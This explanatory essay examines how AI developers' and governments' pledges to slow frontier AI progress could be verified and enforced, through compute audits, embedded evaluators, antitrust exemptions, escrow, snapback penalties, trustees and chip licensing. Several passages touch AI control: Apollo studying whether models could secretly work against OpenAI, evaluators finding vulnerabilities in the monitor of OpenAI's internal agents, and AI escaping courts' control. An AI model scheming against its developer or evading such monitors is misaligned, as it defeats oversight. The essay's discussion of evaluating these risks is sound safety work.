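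Chip monitoring works best on large projects. An Nvidia H100, a chip first sold in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take 100,000 of these chips about a month, or 10,000 of them between nine and ten months. The larger site might need 140 megawatts including cooling, as much as 100,000 American homes. The smaller site would need about 14 megawatts, as many ordinary data centres do. Newer chips do the same work with less power, so each year a violator could hide the same run in a smaller building.

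Even at a known site, power use doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, so telling the two apart requires records of the computing jobs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job, including who started it, which chips it used, how long it ran and what data it used. The company would sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check.

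Each disclosure would also describe about 30 projects from the second group, chosen at random in proportion to their computing power. If a tenth of that group's computing went into making AI more capable, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project (1 − 0.9³⁰), though someone would still have to recognise it from the description. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, perhaps by renting chips elsewhere or mislabelling its research. They think stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6 percent.

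Intelligence agencies are the main means of detecting a project that appears in no records. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American atomic bomb programme because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A lack of publications would be a weaker clue today, since the leading AI companies already keep much of their research secret. Agencies can also miss a great deal, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons programme before its scientists defected. When they find a breach, they may be unable to prove it publicly without exposing their source.

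### The dismissals at OpenAI

Insiders can notice a breach that no instrument would detect, for example when managers relabel a capabilities project as safety research. Whether they report it depends on how whistleblowers are treated. California's AI safety law protects some employees who report a serious danger to the public, but breaking a voluntary promise to slow down might not count as such a danger. An engineer on a secret government project, in China or the United States, could go to prison for telling a foreigner about a breach.

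On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke company policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

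The two accounts may partly describe the same conduct. An employee could break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator information it needs. Outsiders have not seen enough to judge whether the rule or its enforcement was reasonable. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, but a company with something to hide would cite the same interest.

The dismissals' effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Suppose ten employees know of a breach and each has a 20 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 89 percent. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 40 percent. A rival should therefore treat silence from OpenAI's staff as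 weaker evidence that a pledge is being kept than it was before October.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can ask questions and look at internal data themselves, so they do not have to rely on an employee to approach them. Amodei called them the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

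METR was already working at Anthropic when he wrote this in September. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks there from 12 August, held about fifteen interviews and studied data on training, staffing and the use of AI. In October Anthropic announced wider access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions early discussions with Hugging Face.

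Anthropic does not pay METR, which relies mainly on donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses.

According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove confidential information from what METR publishes. The first assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers can see that METR thinks Anthropic has sped up, but they cannot check much of the reasoning.

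The arrangement has already revealed information that the public could not have found out. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The private version of the same document was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It put the central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

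The same work shows how hard it would be to enforce a limit on speed. Using Anthropic's benchmark scores, METR's best estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. If Anthropic had promised to stay below 1.5 times its earlier pace, even evaluators with better access than any rival could expect would have struggled to tell whether it had kept the promise.

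Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny's account gives no reason. This gap is more serious than most of the redactions because nobody outside the company confirmed the division, whereas a company can redact a figure for commercial reasons and still let an evaluator confirm it.

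Critics doubt that METR could challenge Anthropic even with full access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed such ties and has said that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. During the assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The eleven-week assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time.

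These are good reasons not to treat METR like a bank supervisor, which has a legal right of access. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. But it did criticise them, and its main finding embarrassed a company that was calling for a slowdown and about to sell shares. METR was therefore probably not just trying to please the company.

OpenAI's arrangement is newer and narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Each assessor gets the access OpenAI thinks its task needs. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Apollo will have six people at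 OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company.

Apollo's publication terms are unusually clear. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A rival can learn something from a refusal, though an honest company might also refuse in order to protect a trade secret.

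OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards. All four assessors could therefore write favourable reports while the company developed AI as fast as it could. The assessors may still find important faults. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research earlier spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified the fixes.

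### What should the limit count?

Evaluators can check a limit only if it refers to something they can measure. Regulators have often chosen the number of operations used to train a model. California's law, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The number of operations used to train a model is now a weaker guide to what it can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated how many operations the models took.

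If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after two years a company could stay within a limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run and still train a model that would once have taken 9 × 10²⁶. Regulators could lower the limit each year to compensate, but they would need to know how fast algorithms were improving, and Anthropic's redactions included METR's estimates of this.

A limit on individual training runs still has some use, because a company that could combine better algorithms with much bigger runs would advance even faster. But it cannot guarantee a slowdown, and it makes hidden projects more worrying. If 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a frontier model, the owner of the 10,000 chips in the 14-megawatt building could train one, provided they have the algorithms.

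Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better algorithms reduce loss, as does more computing power, so a limit on loss would cover both. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which developers rarely share. But he noted that pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore make its models much better at AI research without lowering their pretraining loss.

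The case for capping the computing used in AI research is that better algorithms come from experiments, which require chips. Kaplan himself still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A cap on all computing used to improve AI would cover experiments as well as the final training run, so a company could not avoid it by pursuing better algorithms instead of larger models.

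In Dean and Larsen's example, a company without a cap spends 66 percent of its computing power on improving capabilities. Under a cap, it could use the spare chips to serve customers or study safety. This would reduce the financial loss for a company that sincerely wanted to slow down, while an opportunist would still lose the research it wanted most. A useful signal requires this difference. When announcing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds up further AI research and progress becomes extremely rapid, by a year. They don't think a year would be enough by itself.

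If a pledge caps research computing as a share of a company's total computing, the amount allowed grows as the total grows. Going from 66 to 15 percent cuts research computing by more than three-quarters, but a company that then expanded its total computing 4.4 times would be doing as much research computing as before. If the auditors' 6 percent error means six percentage points, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent.

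The definition of capabilities research is another weak point. Work that makes a model follow instructions better, for example, may make it both safer and more useful. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work against the cap than leave out useful capabilities research. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but it would remove the incentive to move chips into safety research.

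AI systems may also learn to get more from each experiment, which would weaken a cap over time. But there is some reason to expect the opposite, because some improvements help little in small models and a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Researchers limited to small experiments might discard it. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which effect is larger, and Davidson asks the companies to publish it.

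### Inspection that gives too much away

Companies can have reasons to withhold such data even when they have nothing to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to assure a rival that a state is complying, but what they see may help the rival attack or overtake it. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great powers' competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in the inspections of Iraq after 1991. It was plainest in Iraq, where inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also had to enter places used by Saddam Hussein's security forces, which American intelligence wanted to know about for other reasons.

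In the payoff example, inspection can deter cheating and still be acceptable to the inspected side if the secrets it exposes do little enough harm. Let *t* be the chance that inspectors catch a breach early enough for the rival to respond. An opportunist that cheats gets 5 if it isn't caught in time and 2 if it is, since both sides then race. Its average payoff from cheating is 5 − 3*t*. Complying gives it 4, so it does at least as well by complying once *t* is at least one-third. Suppose that exposed secrets reduce the inspected side's payoff by *L* × *t*. Mutual restraint is worth 2 points more to that side than an open race, so it will accept inspection only if *L* × *t* is no more than 2. Some level of inspection meets both conditions if *L* is at most 6.

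If racing alone becomes worth 50, inspectors must have about a 96 percent chance of catching a breach, and *L* can be no more than about 2.1. Higher stakes therefore require more intrusive inspection but reduce the acceptable harm from the secrets it exposes. Weaker inspection would be enough if violators were penalized when caught.

AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because an inspection can reveal how to build better systems. Inspectors enforcing the INF Treaty could watch a missile being destroyed without learning how to design a better one, but an inspector who reads the code for a training run to check its size may also learn the algorithm. A rival that obtains the algorithm can speed up at once. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its redactions.

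Technical replies to Coe and Vaynman are meant to lower *L* without lowering *t*. A company could give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the records' contents, but it would no longer match them if anyone altered them later. Inspectors would then pick a few entries at random and re-run that work on a sealed computer that reports only whether the results match. Devices attached to chips could also report whether thousands of the chips were working together on one large run, without copying the model.

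The difficulty is that both countries would have to trust the equipment. China would suspect that an American-made monitor was sending its secrets to Washington, and the United States would suspect that a Chinese-made one was hiding a breach. Both could inspect the design and choose at random which copies to install and which to take apart, but this takes time, and much of the equipment Baker and colleagues describe doesn't exist yet. The fingerprints also provide no evidence about chips that were never on the list.

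For now, the companies rely on people who promise to keep secrets. METR sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, which they discuss by codename. Evaluators who know several companies' secrets are still an attractive target. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key in March 2026 that let them run public models at its expense, and that others probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

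Governments that trust each other less than Anthropic trusts METR could begin by sharing facts that reveal little sensitive information, such as the number of chips at each declared site and the power they draw. This would make it harder to assemble a large hidden project from missing chips, though it would not show how fast AI was improving.

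## What could bind a developer or a government to its pledge?

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner", as Felstead recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). A developer could turn such an expectation into a promise by pledging to slow down if others do.

A conditional pledge removes the risk of holding back alone if the developer can see what its rivals are doing before it has given up much. If it takes three months to find out that they are still racing, it has lost three months. Two developers can also race for years without breaking such a pledge, because each is waiting for the other to hold back first.

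To bind itself, a developer has to specify what triggers the pledge, which rivals count as "others" and how everyone will check on them. Without a trigger, it can always claim to be waiting. Without a list of names, it can point to some company, perhaps a Chinese one, that has not slowed down. If nobody can check, it can accuse its rivals of cheating and carry on. Anthropic described the others only as well-resourced developers at or near the frontier in several countries. It acknowledged that a credible pause also needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

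### Five developers and a threshold of four

Suppose each of five developers promises to slow down only if at least four of the five, including itself, do. If nobody slows down, nobody has broken a promise. If exactly four slow down, each of them knows that leaving would release the other three from their promises. The developer that left would then get a payoff of 2 from an open race, as in the payoff example, instead of 4 from mutual restraint, so even an opportunist keeps its promise.

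Developers could move from racing to restraint by giving signed pledges to a third party, who puts them into effect once four have signed. Assume that four developers are enough to produce the full benefit of restraint. A sincere developer then loses nothing by signing. If fewer than three others sign, its signature has no effect. If exactly three others sign, it gets 4 instead of 2, and if all four others sign, it gets 4 instead of 3. It no longer needs to be two-thirds sure that its rivals will show restraint, as long as it can see whether they comply.

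An opportunist would rather be the one left out, because if all four others sign, it gets 5 by racing and only 4 by joining them. It therefore signs only if it thinks its signature is likely enough to be decisive. If all five sign, one can leave without releasing the rest, so an opportunist will try to leave first.

Requiring all five would remove this temptation but make the pledge much less likely to take effect. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of signing, there is a 92 percent chance that at least four sign but only a 59 percent chance that all five do. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not taken effect after thirty years because 44 named countries must all ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

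Counting signatures is not enough either, because the four might be the weakest developers, who would then hold back while the leading developer extended its lead. Requiring the leader to be among the four avoids this, but it also lets the leader block the whole arrangement.

### Why an agreement might be illegal

American developers may not be free to sign such a pledge. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the justification. These usually include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause could count as one.

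*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the antitrust risk of four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. A developer would stop work on a model that fails tests for dangerous abilities, and other developers would stop work on similar models. If each developer truly decides for itself, the risk is low because there is no agreement. A contract between developers to pause is much riskier. Developers could instead each sign with the same outside auditor, who would tell all of them to pause when one failed. They could then better argue that courts should apply the rule of reason, but one company's failure would still hold back another's products. If a law required the pause, complying with it would not violate antitrust law.

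The features that make a pause believable also help to prove, in an antitrust case, that the companies had an agreement. Felstead lists commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and consequences for defectors. A safety defense might not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because its worst risks fall on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

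On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They call the executives' public replies to Amodei an illegal agreement to slow down, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for an exemption. If the public statements are their main evidence, the plaintiffs may struggle, because the executives never settled how much to slow down or for how long. The same vagueness gives rivals little reason to believe the companies.

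Official approval could come as guidance on safety agreements from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but private plaintiffs could still sue and a new administration could withdraw the guidance. An existing law protects joint research, including shared testing, but not agreements to limit output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. He also describes the Law Reform Institute's draft exemption for exchanging information and assistance to reduce the risks of advanced models. Developers could use it to warn each other of a danger, but it might not let them agree to stop development.

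An exemption for pauses would protect developers from lawsuits. Because courts do not enforce illegal contracts, it would also let developers sue a rival that broke an agreement to pause.

Officials in Washington have been hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to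 an exemption. Earlier in the year, however, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Hanley and Rao (2026) go further than Ferguson in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption a ruse. But the request is weak evidence either way, because a sincere developer needs an exemption to make a binding agreement, and an opportunist would also like one, since a joint slowdown could save the companies money. The terms a company accepts would be better evidence. Congress could permit agreements on the speed of training, keep the ban on agreements about prices and customers, and make the exemption expire after a year. A company that mainly wanted to raise its profits would find such an exemption much less attractive.

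### Laws and licences

A law would avoid the antitrust problem and bind every developer in the country, including those that never wanted to slow down. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Government testers or licensed private ones could block a model's release and its training inside the company, so developers would in effect need a licence to continue.

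Amodei's proposed waiting period would start when a company had trained a significantly more capable model. He wants it to last 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has set itself a period of 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors. A sincere developer could well want a long wait for everyone but choose a short one for itself while its rivals don't wait. Anthropic could make its sincerity easier to believe by promising to adopt the 60 days once named rivals did, though its lawyers might object.

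The trigger would be hard to write. If the wait applied only to large improvements, a company could make many small ones. If it applied to every improvement, a company might have to stop using a model because of a minor repair. A regulator would have to choose a measure of capability and keep it up to date.

OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory rules, including tests that a model must pass before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such tests could delay sales, but they would slow research only if "deployment" included use inside the company.

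Other proposals would ban some development. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason magazine, it would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). In November Casar called a ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. None of these proposals has become law.

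Criminal penalties have an advantage over fines, which may no longer deter a company once racing becomes more profitable. An executive's fear of prison does not shrink as the company's profits grow. Prosecutors would still have to prove who ordered the forbidden work.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, objects that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argues that approvals would hold back American companies while China accepted no such limits (Fortune, 2026). A slow regulator is a real danger, but some delay is the purpose of the law. His point about China is stronger, because an American law cannot bind Chinese developers.

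A law only loosely binds the government that passes it. Congress can repeal it, a president can decline to enforce it, and either could exempt a military project. China would therefore have more reason to believe that such a law was slowing Anthropic than that the United States had given up the race.

### Lawsuits and deposits

Courts can already make a developer pay for harm it causes through carelessness. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says new regulation should not weaken this liability, and that a company should remain liable even if it obeys an AI law. Both he and Mowshowitz think liability alone is not enough.

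Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but does little to enforce a promise to slow down. A company that breaks its promise owes nothing if it harms nobody, and a company that does cause harm cannot pay more than it has. If racing creates a 1 percent chance of $10 trillion in damage, the expected cost is $100 billion, but a company worth $500 billion has an expected loss of at most $5 billion. A company that used superintelligence to escape the control of the courts would pay nothing.

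Investors can also sue a listed company that misleads them. Anthropic could be liable if it told shareholders that it had delayed a training run but secretly went ahead, and its shares fell when the truth came out. The risk of a lawsuit makes its statements about past delays somewhat more believable, but it does not stop the company from openly changing its plans.

A developer could instead leave a deposit with a third party, an arrangement called escrow, and lose it if caught breaking its pledge. The deposit deters a breach when *F* × *q* is greater than *g*, where *F* is the amount forfeited, *q* is the chance of detection, and *g* is the gain from racing. In the payoff example, an opportunist gains 1 by racing against a restrained rival, so if the chance of detection is one in four, the forfeit must be more than 4.

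A developer that could gain $10 billion by cheating would have to deposit more than $40 billion, about half of what Anthropic raised in its November share sale. If the chance of detection rose to one in two, the minimum would fall to $20 billion.

In this calculation, a developer caught cheating loses only its deposit. If its rival also learns of the breach in time to respond, the developer gets 2 instead of 5. Cheating is then worth 4.25 on average before subtracting any lost deposit, only 0.25 more than complying, so the deposit need only exceed 1. Detecting a breach early can therefore greatly reduce the deposit needed.

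A fixed deposit would deter a company less once AI had made it far richer. A developer could deposit its own shares instead, since their value would rise with its success. But if racing would raise the company's value by 10 percent and the chance of detection is one in four, the developer would have to deposit more than 36 percent of its shares to remove the incentive to race. If racing would raise the company's value by more than a third, even depositing all the shares would not be enough.

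No AI developer is known to have made a deposit of this kind, and Patell and Guest list escrow among their more speculative ideas. Governments have used escrow to settle debts. In 1981, for example, Iran agreed to keep money in an account in the Netherlands to pay American claims, and to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. A tribunal could work out what Iran owed, but deciding whether a country was developing AI too fast would be much harder.

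### A penalty that worked in one direction

In 2015 Iran accepted an automatic penalty as part of a much larger agreement to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. If one of the other parties complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Under this arrangement, known as snapback, Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

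Nothing comparable restrained the United States, which faced no automatic penalty for leaving the deal. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran's main remedy was to stop complying as well, and it began to exceed the limits in 2019.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions on Iran returned a month later. The procedure worked, but governments had to choose to trigger it. The three countries waited six years after Iran's first breaches and acted only seven weeks before their right to do so expired. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which weakened the sanctions in practice.

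An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI would need a penalty for whichever side broke it. If Washington relaxed its chip controls in return for a Chinese slowdown, the controls could return automatically if China broke the deal. China would want a similar protection in case a new American president abandoned the deal, such as an automatic limit on China's sales of rare earth metals to American industry. Either government could still decide that winning the race was worth the penalty.

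The two governments would also have to agree on who could declare a breach. If either could declare one alone, it could escape the deal by making a false accusation. If both had to agree, the guilty one would refuse. A panel with a neutral chair would avoid both problems, but great powers rarely let outsiders rule on their security.

### What Anthropic's trustees can do

A developer can also try to protect its pledge from its own investors. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's board and may not directly hold its shares. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it disclosed that the trust would share power with the seven co-founders. Their company holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything except board elections, according to Fortune.

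Public shareholders therefore have almost no power to make Anthropic speed up. This partly addresses the worry that new owners would disregard a promise they never made. The founders can give away most of their wealth without losing their votes, but their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

Anthropic's trust structure does much less to stop the founders and trustees from changing their minds. The trust's powers have no end date, but an amendment could weaken them. Even with its present powers, the trust acts mainly by choosing directors, so if Anthropic broke a promise to slow down, the trustees would have to decide that the breach mattered and then find directors willing to overrule the company's management.

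Binding a developer to its pledge is hard, even for a board with the legal power to remove the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days after employees and investors took his side.

Rivals would have more assurance if the trustees could veto something specific, such as any training run that exceeded a published limit. Anthropic could also require any amendment to the trust to wait two years before taking effect, the same notice Japan had to give before leaving the naval treaty. Rivals would then have time to respond if the company loosened its restraints.

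### Limits built into chips

All these devices rely on people to punish or prevent a breach. Patell and Guest call an action that makes breaking a promise very difficult or impossible a "foreclosure guarantee". They have promises about use in mind, but a technical limit could also make a pledge to slow down hard to break.

A manufacturer could build chips that need a digital licence to work at full speed. Each licence would allow a certain number of operations, after which the chip would slow down until its owner obtained another licence. If the United States and China each had to sign every licence, either could stop both countries' large training runs by refusing to sign.

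A limit built into chips would work without anyone having to catch violators, so the strength of the temptation to cheat would matter less. But a skilled owner might disable the limit, or a spy might steal the key used to sign licences. A government could also order its chipmakers to leave the limit out. Each country would worry that the other had a hidden way to switch off its chips, including those in hospitals and banks.

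Chips already in use would remain a problem for years. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year and all new chips had the limit, an eighth of the stock would still be unrestricted after three years. A developer needs only about 10,000 advanced chips to train a frontier model in less than a year, so even a small share of the stock could be enough to train one.

### The price of being bound

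A strong penalty can punish a developer that has kept its word. Suppose auditors detect a real breach 25 percent of the time but wrongly report one 5 percent of the time. Cheating then adds only 20 percentage points to the chance of losing the deposit, so deterring a breach that would gain the developer 1 takes a deposit of more than 5, compared with more than 4 if there were no false alarms. An honest developer would lose about 0.25 on average at each check. With a check every three months, it would have a 34 percent chance of at least one false alarm in two years, so a sincere company might reasonably refuse to sign.

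A false alarm could do even more damage under the five developers' conditional pledge. If the others wrongly believed that two had resumed racing, all of them would be free to resume. Allowing time for an appeal would reduce this danger but would also give a developer that had actually cheated more time to get ahead.

A binding promise can also lock in a bad rule. A limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run, for example, would not have restrained most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A rule can also be too strict and block work that would make AI safer. Developers could let an independent body revise the rule, but that body could also weaken it. An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad rule, but an opportunist could use the time to prepare for the rule to lapse.

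Those who never sign may gain the most. In the five-developer example, the one left out gets 5 while the others get 4. The signatories could reserve the right to resume once an outsider came within, say, six months of catching up. That would protect their lead, but it would let the outsider decide when the slowdown ended. Governments could do more by denying advanced chips to companies that refused to join. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Both claims weaken as China learns to make its own chips.

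The table compares the devices as they stood in early December 2026.

| Device | Who enforces it | What triggers it | How someone could undo it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pledge | The other signatories, by racing again | Enough named rivals slowing down | Leaving, or disputing whether others comply | Only as a stated expectation |
| Law or licence | Regulators and courts | A model or activity the law defines | Repeal, exemptions or weak enforcement | Some safety rules, but no American speed limit |
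| Liability | Injured people and courts | Harm caused by carelessness | A legal shield, or bankruptcy | Yes, but for harm, not speed |
| Escrow | Whoever holds the deposit | A finding of breach | Capturing the holder, or outgrowing the deposit | Not for AI |
| Automatic penalty | Governments | A formal complaint | Withdrawal, or refusal to apply the penalty | In the Iran agreement, but not for AI |
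| Control by trustees | Trustees, through the board | Their own judgement | Amending their powers, or pressure from staff and investors | At Anthropic, but not tied to a pledge to slow down |
| Limits in chips | The chips and whoever issues licences | An expired or missing licence | Tampering, stolen keys or unrestricted chips | Not as a limit on AI training |
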